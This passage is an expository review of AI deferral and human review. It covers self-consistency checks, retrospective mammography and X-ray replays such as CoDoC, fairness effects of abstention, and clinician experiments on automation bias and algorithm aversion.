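3. The model answers eight more times with the documents in view, under an instruction to change its answer only if the evidence warrants it.
4. The system records what share of the new answers keep the original choice.

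In one case, a patient developed pneumonia a week after entering hospital with a stroke. All eight answers wrongly named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia outside hospital. After the search turned to infections acquired in hospital, all eight new answers correctly named *Staphylococcus aureus*.

Across three benchmarks, the majority answer changed on 14.0% to 26.5% of questions with a wrong unanimous answer and on 3.3% to 5.5% of those with a correct one. The documents caused most of these changes. On MedQA, the instruction alone changed no majority answers, and unrelated documents changed only 1.0% of the wrong ones.

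On MedQA, the check changed about 14 of the 100 wrong answers and 27 of the 646 correct ones. A changed majority is therefore a useful warning, since about 34% of the changed answers had been wrong. The error rate among unchanged answers was still 12.2%, barely below the original 13.4%, so an unchanged majority offers little reassurance. The share of new answers that kept the original choice is more informative than the majority alone, and combining it with the explanation score gave an AUROC of 0.685.

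### Is a 9% error rate good enough?

Wang and colleagues then used Learn-then-Test to choose a threshold on the combined score, with 95% confidence that no more than 15% of accepted answers would be wrong. They tested a grid of thresholds so that a few high-scoring errors could not end the search. On average, the system accepted 55.3% of unanimous answers, or about 32% of all MedQA questions, and 9.0% of the accepted answers were wrong.

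The certified limit of 15% is higher than the 13.4% error rate from accepting every unanimous answer, but the calibration sample was too small to certify that simpler policy. The checks improved the selection, since accepting 55.3% of unanimous answers at random would have left the error rate at 13.4%. At these rates, the system would accept about 412 of all 746 unanimous answers, including 37 wrong ones, and refer 63 wrong answers and 271 correct ones to a clinician.

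A 9% error rate is too high for decisions that no clinician checks. If a clinician's review were always right, accepting the answers without review would make sense only if a wrong answer cost less than about 11 reviews. Treating the wrong infection can easily cost more than that. The error rate might be tolerable for drafts that a clinician will check anyway, but then the system doesn't replace the review.

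The average also hides differences between specialties. In emergency medicine, 19.1% of accepted answers were wrong, above the 15% limit, compared with 4.0% in endocrinology. These figures are rough because they come from only 42 and 51 unanimous questions, respectively, but the guarantee covers only the average, so it allows such differences.

A stricter limit is possible, but the system then accepts fewer answers. With 875 calibration questions and a limit of 10%, it accepted 21.9% of unanimous answers, or about 13% of all questions, and 6.5% of the accepted answers were wrong. A better model may help more than better checks. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model of the same size, was wrong on only 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers before any checks. However, the test questions include a complete description of the patient and a list of options that contains the right answer, which real cases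 lack.

### Changing the input, and asking too early

Another way to make agreement more informative is to change the input without changing its meaning. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tested this with 1,050 synthetic charts, each drawn in eight styles, and three small vision-language models that answered questions about them. A program drew the charts, so the right answer was known exactly and was the same in every style. The majority answer across the eight drawings was 4.8 to 6.3 points more accurate than the majority of eight answers about one drawing. Agreement across drawings also predicted correctness better than agreement among answers about one drawing, with an AUROC about 0.10 higher on average.

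The kind of change mattered more than the number of changes. Switching the software that drew the chart produced far more disagreement than changing colours or gridlines. The equivalent for text would be finding rewordings that expose mistakes, though rewording won't expose a mistake the model makes on every version of a message.

Khanbayov and Kurban also derived how much agreement is enough to show that an answer is right. If no single wrong answer makes up more than 1/*L* of the model's wrong answers, none can make up more than 1/*L* of all its answers, so in the long run any answer with a larger share must be right. If wrong answers are spread evenly over three options, agreement above one third is enough. If only one wrong answer is possible, as for a detector that can only clear or flag, *L* is 1 and no level of agreement is enough.

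On charts where the leading answer was wrong, the median *L* ranged from 1.33 to 1.50 across models, which implies thresholds of 67% to 75%. But the median is not a safe bound, because errors were at least as concentrated in half of those cases.

Training a model to agree with itself can make it less accurate. Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned one model on its own majority answers. In all five runs, agreement on unfamiliar chart types rose while the accuracy of the majority answer fell by 10.4 to 27.2 points. They note that other researchers found gains from similar training on natural images, so the result may depend on the task. An operator who retrains detectors on the cases they agreed about should check that accuracy has risen along with agreement.

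The votes are even less independent when they come from a single line of reasoning. To save computation, some systems repeatedly ask a reasoning model for its current answer and stop it once the answers agree. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested 3,520 of these stopping rules on two models and three sets of competition mathematics problems. None met any of three standards fixed in advance, the strictest of which required saving at least 10% of computation while losing no more than one percentage point of accuracy. A rule based on the model's confidence at natural breaks in its reasoning met all three. At the strictest standard, it saved 28.2% of computation and lost 0.33 points of accuracy.

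In one test, stopping the model once three answers matched gave 50.5% accuracy, against 90.7% when it finished reasoning. Early answers were often placeholders. In the first tenth of the reasoning, rewording the request for an answer changed the answer 54% of the time. A stricter rule, which required 12 matching answers, still stopped on 216 answers that the model would later have abandoned. The model would have gone on to the right answer in 155 of those cases, while stopping preserved a right answer that it would have lost in only 16. Mo and colleagues conclude that such agreement shows only that an answer has persisted.

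### Audits and calibrated probabilities

An operator who relies on agreement should have people read a random sample of the agreed cases, including those that every model cleared. The sample should be random because auditors who pick suspicious-looking messages tend to overlook the kinds of threat they don't expect. Even a large sample gives only a rough estimate. In the example with a million messages, if an audit of 10,000 that both detectors cleared found five threats, both detectors could have missed between about 150 and 1,050 threats in total.

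Running the detectors on known threats estimates the joint miss rate more precisely than the random audit, with less work. If both detectors miss the same 14 of 300 threats, the joint miss rate is probably between 2.6% and 7.7%. The known threats must come from sources independent of the detectors, such as user reports or police cases. These sources also miss some threats, because people may not report a threat they don't recognise, so this test can supplement the random audit but can't replace it.

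With enough labelled cases, the operator can estimate how often cases with each pattern of votes are positive and compare that frequency with the cost thresholds. In the example, threats make up 0.05% of the messages that both detectors clear, 1.5% of those they disagree about and 30% of those both flag. The review zone for a perfect reviewer runs from 1% to 80%, so the last two groups should go to review. For the fallible reviewer, it runs from 1.4% to 25%, so the system should flag the last group itself. This is why the lowest-cost rule in the first table depends on the reviewer.

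Agreement can also be one input among several. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) trained a model to predict which of three small language models had answered correctly. Its inputs included the similarity of the answers, the coherence of the reasoning, and each model's stated confidence and past accuracy. On 800 test questions, its choices were 8.1 points more accurate than a majority vote and 4.6 points more accurate than the best single model, which was itself more accurate than the majority vote. Its probabilities were also closer to the actual outcomes. Measures of agreement were the most useful inputs, but the others improved the results further.

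This was a small study of question answering. A threat detector would need its own labelled cases, as well as inputs that can reveal a shared blind spot, such as how unfamiliar a message is.

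## Retrospective studies on medical images and records

Hospitals keep old scans and records, often with a later diagnosis that shows whether the patient was ill. A retrospective study can use them to replay a deferral rule:

1. Run the AI on a stored case and apply the rule to its score.
2. If the rule clears or flags the case, count that as the decision.
3. If the rule defers, look up what the clinician decided at the time and count that instead.
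4. Compare the decision with the known outcome.

A replay can include thousands of positive cases and uses real clinicians' errors instead of a formula. But step 3 assumes clinicians would have made the same decisions if the AI had already handled some of the cases.

*Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* (2019) tested the basic idea of deferral before the two studies that set the pattern for later work. It used a model to diagnose more than half of a set of chest X-rays and referred those on which the model had low confidence to a group of radiologists. The combination diagnosed pneumonia more accurately than the model or the radiologists alone.

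### Decision referral in mammography

In Germany's breast-screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference settles disagreements. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated what would have happened if one of the two had used an AI with a review zone, an approach they called *decision referral*. In their main version, they set the lower threshold so that 97% of the cancers in a validation set scored above it, and the upper threshold so that 98% of the healthy mammograms scored below it.

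The table shows the results for 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal mammograms from two screening sites that had supplied no training data. The last column gives the share of mammograms that the AI correctly cleared.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly cleared by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main version | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
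| Decision referral, wider automatic clearing | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, wider automatic flagging | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The main combination was better than the radiologist on both measures, even though the AI alone was worse on both. This is possible because the AI was much more reliable on the cases it did not defer. Its AUROC for telling cancers from healthy mammograms was 0.982 on those cases, compared with 0.951 overall.

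About 3% of cancers score below the lower threshold, so the system misses them, including some that the radiologist had caught at the time. Its sensitivity was still higher overall because it flagged a larger number of cancers that she had missed.

The data included only cancers that screening had found, so the two readers together had a sensitivity of 100% by definition. The replay left out *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. When both radiologists had missed a tumour, the study did not count whether the AI cleared or flagged it.

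The replay also tested a more automatic system than Leibig and colleagues intended. In practice, the radiologist would see a pre-filled normal report for a case the AI had cleared, and a warning if she was about to dismiss one it had flagged. The replay assumed she would always accept both. Vara, which developed the system and employed several of the researchers, funded the study. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports later prospective work in the German programme.

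### CoDoC: comparing the AI with the clinician at each score

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, set the thresholds with a system called CoDoC, which learns the AI scores at which the clinician does better than the AI. It needs only the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each stored case, so a hospital can add it to a commercial AI without retraining that AI or having access to its internal workings.

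CoDoC weights sensitivity by λ and specificity by 1 − λ. Suppose the AI would clear a case with score *z*. Deferring helps if the patient is ill and the clinician notices, and hurts if the patient is healthy and the clinician raises a false alarm. The system should therefore defer when

λ · *f*(*z*, clinician flags | ill) > (1 − λ) · *f*(*z*, clinician flags | healthy)

where *f* is how common that combination of score and opinion is among ill or healthy patients. For a case the AI would flag, the comparison uses the patients whom the clinician dismisses, and the system defers if the gain in specificity outweighs the loss in sensitivity. This is the earlier cost rule for a fallible reviewer, except that her error rates can vary with the AI's score and her time is free unless the operator adds a penalty for deferring.

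Many pairs of thresholds look equally good on the stored data when there are few positive cases. CoDoC smooths the four distributions before comparing them, which leaves one best pair. The smoothing helped when fewer than about 1,000 cases were available for tuning. On large datasets, CoDoC gave nearly the same results as searching for thresholds directly, as Leibig and colleagues had done.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. British screening uses two readers, with a third opinion if needed.

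| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with deferral to two readers, tuned for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with deferral to two readers, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |

Sensitivity is much lower than in the German study, at least partly because the British figures include cancers that screening missed. Including them makes the British test harder. The version tuned for specificity matched or beat two readers on both measures and cut the average number of human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

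The version tuned for sensitivity is harder to judge. The paper calls its specificity "non-inferior" to that of two readers, but the test allowed a loss of up to five percentage points. The actual loss was one point, which raises false alarms by about a quarter. Among these women, this version would find about 14 more cancers and raise 250 more false alarms, or 18 for each additional cancer. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, as assumed earlier, that is only just worthwhile.

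At a hospital in New York, CoDoC raised specificity from 84.5% for a single reader to 90.9%, while sensitivity stayed at 96.7%. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so CoDoC and the reader each missed one.

CoDoC helped only some of the AI systems tested for tuberculosis screening. In Dhaka, Bangladesh, five commercial systems and a group of radiologists had read chest X-rays from 23,954 people to decide who needed a tuberculosis test. Deferral raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the systems without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. It gave no clear benefit for the other two, which were the strongest and much better than the radiologists.

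To test whether a better rule could have helped those two, the researchers allowed up to ten separate review zones and tuned them on the test data itself. This gave the rule an unfair advantage, but results barely improved. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for reviews, because a rule that doesn't help even on the data used to tune it will not help on new cases.

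Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) described the medical setting as hypothetical when they announced the system in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, and the original paper calls for prospective studies. A later study that builds on the idea, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, reduced the need for radiologists to assess liver scans by 73.7% to 92.0% in its test sets.

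### Better accuracy with many misses

A system can become much more accurate on the cases it keeps and still miss disease. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of an image classifier to find abnormalities such as polyps and inflammation in pictures of the digestive tract. To simulate a change of equipment, they trained on 837 images of one size and tested on 5,909 images of other sizes. The system kept the 25% of test images it was most certain about and deferred the rest.

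| | All images | Most certain 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.3% | 85.2% |
| Specificity | 84.5% | 98.5% |
| Sensitivity | 46.1% | 61.1% |

From these rates, we estimate that about 525 of the 1,477 retained images were abnormal and that the system missed about 200 of them, so roughly 18% of the images it cleared would show disease. With the costs used earlier, clearing a case makes sense only if the probability of disease is below 1%.

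Using uncertainty to choose which 75% of images to send for review caught about 85% of the misses. Choosing the same number at random would have caught about 75%, assuming a perfect reviewer.

Part of the problem is that the study measured uncertainty by entropy, which is the same for a probability of 0.1 as for 0.9, so the rule has the flaws of a single confidence threshold. Recalibration brought the probabilities much closer to the observed frequencies but left the AUROC at about 0.72. A cost-based rule using the corrected probabilities would therefore probably have cleared very few images.

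*Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut, 2026) tested models that outline liver tumours on CT scans. It scored them with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 if the model's outline matches the expert's exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. On 118 patients from other hospitals, the best model averaged 0.366 and failed completely on 28.8% of cases. After it deferred the 30% of cases with the lowest confidence, the average rose to 0.516 and complete failures fell to 7.2%.

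The improvement came largely from removing patients with small tumours. The 35 deferred patients had a median tumour volume of 1.9 mL, compared with 27 mL for those retained. Kutlu and colleagues conclude that deferral makes the failures visible, so that a radiologist can deal with them, but does not solve the small-tumour problem. Three models with different designs failed on mostly the same patients, so disagreement between them would have been a poor alternative basis for deferral.

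The model had found no tumour in 22 of the 35 deferred patients. Deferring them seems an obvious choice because every patient in the test had a tumour. In ordinary use, the same rule would send every scan without a detected tumour to a radiologist, including scans of healthy livers, for which an empty outline is correct.

The score for a patient can also be high even when the model misses small tumours. Many patients had several tumours, and the best model detected only 3% of individual tumours smaller than 1 mL. It could outline a large tumour well and not defer the case, but leave the small ones unmarked.

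### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Other systems clear normal chest X-rays and pass everything else to a radiologist, so they need only the lower threshold. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of this approach, nine of them retrospective. The pooled sensitivity was 97.8% (95% confidence interval 94.8% to 99.1%). On average, the systems handled 42.3% of images without a radiologist.

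The results behind both averages vary widely. The share of images the AI handled alone ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. The review calls 42.3% a weighted average, but it equals the unweighted mean of the 12 datasets in its table. If each image counts equally, the figure is about 77%, because three very large datasets contain nearly all the images.

The system that cleared the highest share of images, 99.8% of about a million X-rays in India, missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal ones, a sensitivity of 66.7%. Yet only 0.1% of the images it cleared were abnormal. The example of 1,000 messages has the same gap between the false omission rate and the false-negative rate.

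The number of misses also depends on how common abnormalities are among the patients X-rayed. At the pooled sensitivity, Vasilev and colleagues calculate 99 missed abnormalities per 10,000 images if 45% are abnormal, but almost none if 0.2% are. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low, partly because five of the studies had a high risk of bias. Their conclusion that these systems are ready for clinical practice is stronger than that rating supports.

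### Auditor models that hide doubtful predictions

An alternative to deferral is to let the clinician decide every case but hide AI predictions that are likely to be wrong. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) trained a second model, the *auditor*, to decide which predictions to hide. They used emergency-department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and a hospital in Boston. The two tasks were to predict at triage which patients would die or need intensive care, and to predict at discharge which would return within 30 days.

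The records contained the clinicians' original decisions but not how they would have responded to the AI, so the researchers simulated the responses with two rules. The simulated clinicians always accepted a prediction for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had several chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and accepted 20% of predictions for everyone else. They changed a decision only if the AI predicted a worse outcome than they had predicted. The table gives the AUROC for each arrangement, using the best of three auditors.

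| Task and hospital | Clinician alone | AI alone | All predictions shown | Doubtful ones hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

Hiding the AI's predictions prevented most of the harm from bad advice where the clinicians were better than the AI, but it discarded useful advice where the AI was better. It was the best arrangement only for discharges in Nashville. In Boston, the clinicians did better with no AI.

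The second rule also limits the simulation. The simulated clinicians never accepted a more optimistic prediction from the AI, so it could cause false alarms but could never lead them to drop a correct warning. In real use, such false reassurance could be more dangerous than false alarms.

### Unequal effects across patient groups

Deferral can improve average accuracy while making a system less accurate for some patients. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five datasets of images and text, including 156,848 chest X-rays labelled for fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, whose illness may be undiagnosed.

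On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the model abstained more. The group with the lowest accuracy had mixed results on the X-rays and two other datasets, and its accuracy fell on a dataset of celebrity photographs. On the fifth dataset, which tested reasoning about pairs of sentences, every group improved but the gap between groups widened. When the model abstained on half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

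The explanation uses the *margin*, which is the model's confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. If the model abstains whenever its confidence is below τ, its accuracy on the remaining cases is

*A*(τ) = (1 − *F*(τ)) / (*F*(−τ) + 1 − *F*(τ))

where *F*(τ) is the share of cases with a margin below τ. Suppose the margins in two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1.5 for the majority and −0.5 for the minority. Without abstention, accuracy is 93% for the majority and 31% for the minority. With τ = 1, it rises to 99% for the majority but falls to 18% for the minority, because most of the minority's high-confidence answers are wrong.

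Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric curves, abstention raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. When they trained the model to minimise its loss on the worst-off group, abstention improved accuracy for every group, but this training requires knowing each training case's group.

Their results cover only the cases that the model does not defer. The reviewer also affects whether patients end up worse off. CoDoC had no information about age, but it deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the AI raised more false alarms than the reader did. This recovered much of the lost specificity, but the AI and reader together still did not beat the reader alone in that group.

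Brown and colleagues measured fairness by averaging the gaps between groups in true-positive rate and false-positive rate. For their realistic AI, hiding doubtful predictions was usually fairer than showing them all. But when the clinicians were more accurate than the AI, they were also at least as fair on their own. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can amplify disparities if uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. Those patients may get less of the AI's help where it is useful, or wait longer for a reviewer.

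The evidence is still limited because researchers usually study fairness and deferral separately. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) points out that medical fairness benchmarks leave out deferral and human-AI cooperation benchmarks leave out fairness.

### What a replay cannot show

A stored decision comes from a clinician who worked without the AI. Once the AI removes the easy cases, she may concentrate better on the rest or tire sooner, and she may assume that the AI has already caught anything obvious. Even a small change in her performance could matter. In the German replay, sensitivity rose by 2.6 percentage points. If 40% of cancers fell in the review zone, a drop of 6.5 points in the radiologist's sensitivity on those cases would cancel that gain. Hiding some predictions could also lead clinicians to trust every prediction they do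 see.

The recorded outcome may also be wrong or missing. Leibig and colleagues required a normal follow-up before counting a mammogram as healthy, which can exclude women who left the programme or had reached its upper age limit. In the New York data, a cancer counted only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days. In the chest X-ray review, the reference was generally radiologists' reports, so an abnormality that both the AI and the radiologist missed would count as a correct clearance. The tuberculosis data avoid this problem because everyone in the analysis had a laboratory test, whatever the X-ray showed.

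Treatment can also distort the record. If a triage nurse correctly rates a patient as urgent and fast treatment keeps him out of intensive care, her decision appears as a false alarm in Brown and colleagues' data.

Results also look better than they should if researchers choose the threshold on the same cases they use to test it. Leibig et al. and Dvijotham et al. set their thresholds on separate data. The endoscopy study ranked its test images by uncertainty and kept the least uncertain 25%, but in clinical use the threshold has to be set before the next patient arrives.

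Kutlu and colleagues tested how much this matters by setting thresholds on 15 patients from one dataset and applying them to the 118 from another. Two of their models then kept 8 to 13 percentage points more cases than intended. The third kept only 40.7% of cases instead of the intended 70%, so a hospital that had staffed for reviewing 30% of scans would have had to review almost twice as many.

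## Experiments with human reviewers

In the replays of old scans and records, researchers assumed that clinicians would decide a deferred case just as they had without an AI. They can test this by giving participants the same cases with different information about the AI. Participants usually know that no patient depends on their answers, so the differences between conditions are better evidence than the error rates themselves.

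### Telling the reviewer that the AI deferred

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Most of these pictures are empty because heat or wind set off the camera. Their AI deferred about 1% of pictures. They showed 80 of the deferred pictures to 198 people recruited online and asked whether each picture contained an animal. Each person judged 20 pictures with each of four messages. We estimated the last two figures in the table from the averages in the paper.

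| What the reviewer saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the AI | 58.4% |
| That the AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's answer | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

Knowing that the AI had deferred may have made people concentrate harder, though the experiment did not measure effort. Seeing the AI's answer made them less accurate overall. It raised their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on pictures the AI got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on pictures the AI got wrong. People already agreed with most of the AI's correct answers, which left less room for improvement. The drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong is an example of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong.

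Bondi and colleagues chose the 80 pictures so that the AI was right on exactly half. If the gains and losses stayed the same, showing the AI's answer would help only if the AI were right on more than 63% of deferred pictures. It was right on 57.7% of all the pictures it deferred, so hiding the answer would still be better, but by less than one point. They doubt that their results would hold for other datasets or for experts.

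*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) found a less favourable effect in medicine. In the study, 259 US clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any of which could be present. Each clinician assessed three patients without AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the predictions most likely to mislead. The table covers only those predictions, about 90% of which were wrong.

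| | No AI | Prediction shown | Deferral message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False-negative rate | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra false positives but not the extra misses. Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they were required to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. They could also still see the AI's predictions for the patient's other conditions, which may have drawn their attention away from the deferred one. Reviewers of the wildlife pictures had only one question to answer per picture, so no other predictions could distract them.

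The no-AI cases always came first, so tiredness or practice may explain part of the rise in misses. The comparison between the two AI groups doesn't have this problem, and their miss rates were almost the same. Misses rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, which no deployed system could do.

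An increase in misses this large would affect whether to defer. With the costs used earlier, clinician review is worthwhile for some cases at the no-AI error rates, but for none at the error rates with the deferral message.

### Following wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial to measure how much wrong advice from a language model affects physicians (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources. The researchers gave the control group error-free recommendations and planted errors in the other group's recommendations for three of the six cases.

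Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The control group averaged 84.9% and the other group 73.3%; the adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of the control group's cases and 76.1% of the other group's. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

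The 14-point difference is between physicians given wrong advice and a control group given correct advice, so it includes the help the control group got from that advice. The trial therefore can't show whether physicians would have done better without AI. The score is also an average over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

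*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning system in a follow-up with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations again contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, other models can probably spot a planted error more easily than one they would make themselves, and the traffic light could be green when all the models share an error.

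Reviewers can also recognise what a case is and still follow the AI on what to do about it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, October 2026) reported a simulation with 20 radiology residents. Each resident read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, without images, rated how suspicious the findings were on the standard BI-RADS scale, and chose the next step, such as a biopsy or routine annual screening. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk that either matched or contradicted the experts' view.

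Residents chose the right next step 84.0% of the time with a correct estimate and 67.3% of the time with a wrong one. Nearly all of this drop came from residents in their first three years, whose accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3% overall and from 92% to 48% on malignant cases. Advanced residents' accuracy fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%.

Residents who saw a wrong estimate still chose the correct BI-RADS category in 93 of 150 evaluations, but in 18 of those 93 (19.4%) they changed the next step to follow the estimate. Advanced residents chose only eight wrong next steps in total after a wrong estimate, so at least ten of the 18 came from early-stage residents. Early-stage residents chose the correct category in 29 evaluations, so they changed the next step to follow the wrong estimate in at least a third of them.

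Dusunceli Atman and colleagues conclude that trainees keep their independence when they categorise a finding but give it up when they decide what to do. They contrast the 19.4% with the reverse pattern, a wrong category with the right next step, which they put at 4.3% of evaluations. But their own totals imply at least 17%. Residents chose the right next step 101 times after a wrong estimate, and at most 75 of these also had the right category, which leaves at least 26 of 150. The paper also gives no equivalent of the 19.4% for correct estimates, so residents might have chosen some of the 18 wrong next steps even with a correct estimate.

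Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were always correct, so the radiologists had reason to trust the rest. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

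Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring but less direct. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could barely tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This suggests that physicians with the chatbot didn't simply copy its content, but it doesn't show that they would have caught its errors.

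One possible remedy is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. However, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 70 physicians, found no clear harm from showing the AI's opinion first. Physicians who saw it first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored slightly higher than either group, so following it did little harm. The order could matter more on deferred cases, where the AI is less reliable.

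### Ignoring correct advice

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Twenty-two endoscopists assessed 96 videos with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. We calculated the percentages in the table from the paper's counts of 1,034 pairs of answers.

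| Answer without AI | AI's advice | Number | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 640 | 98% |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 71% |
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 36% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 84 | 6% |

The AI was right 85% of the time. The endoscopists were right 69% of the time without it and 74% with it. In 165 assessments (16% of the total), they gave a wrong answer despite correct advice. They also made almost all of these errors without the AI, and abandoned a correct answer in only 11 cases.

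Roser and colleagues attribute this to *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better. In interviews, endoscopists often said only that the AI's advice "did not feel right". But the table suggests that they also had trouble telling good advice from bad. When the AI contradicted their unaided answer, they adopted its answer 36% of the time if it was right and 29% if it was wrong.

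The paper estimates that "blind trust" in the AI would have made about 16% more assessments correct, but this estimate leaves out the 55 assessments in which the endoscopists were right and the AI was wrong. With those included, always following the AI would have raised accuracy by 10.6 points, still twice the improvement the endoscopists achieved by using their own judgement.

Neither always showing the AI's answer nor always hiding it is best for every case. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, propose showing it only when it reduces the reviewer's expected error. For a case *x*, the value of showing it is

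VoI(*x*) = *r*₀(*x*) − *r*₁(*x*)

where *r*₀ is the expected error without the answer and *r*₁ is the expected error with it. To estimate the two, some people judge a case with the AI's answer and others judge it without. In two experiments, this rule did better than letting people choose when to see the advice or about as well, depending on the task. The results suggest that people may follow advice less when it appears automatically than when they ask for it.

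### Rare positives and frequent false alarms

Deferral also changes the mix of cases a reviewer sees. In the earlier batch of 1,000 messages, 1% of all messages but 4% of deferred ones were threats. This could affect how many threats she misses, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did.

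Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, likewise found that radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening workload, which raised the share of cases with cancer from 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed only 12%. Their false alarm rate was also higher in the laboratory, 27% compared with 20%, although that difference could be due to chance.

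All six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so the signs of those seven were visible. However, the laboratory differed from the clinic in more than the share of cancers, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study.

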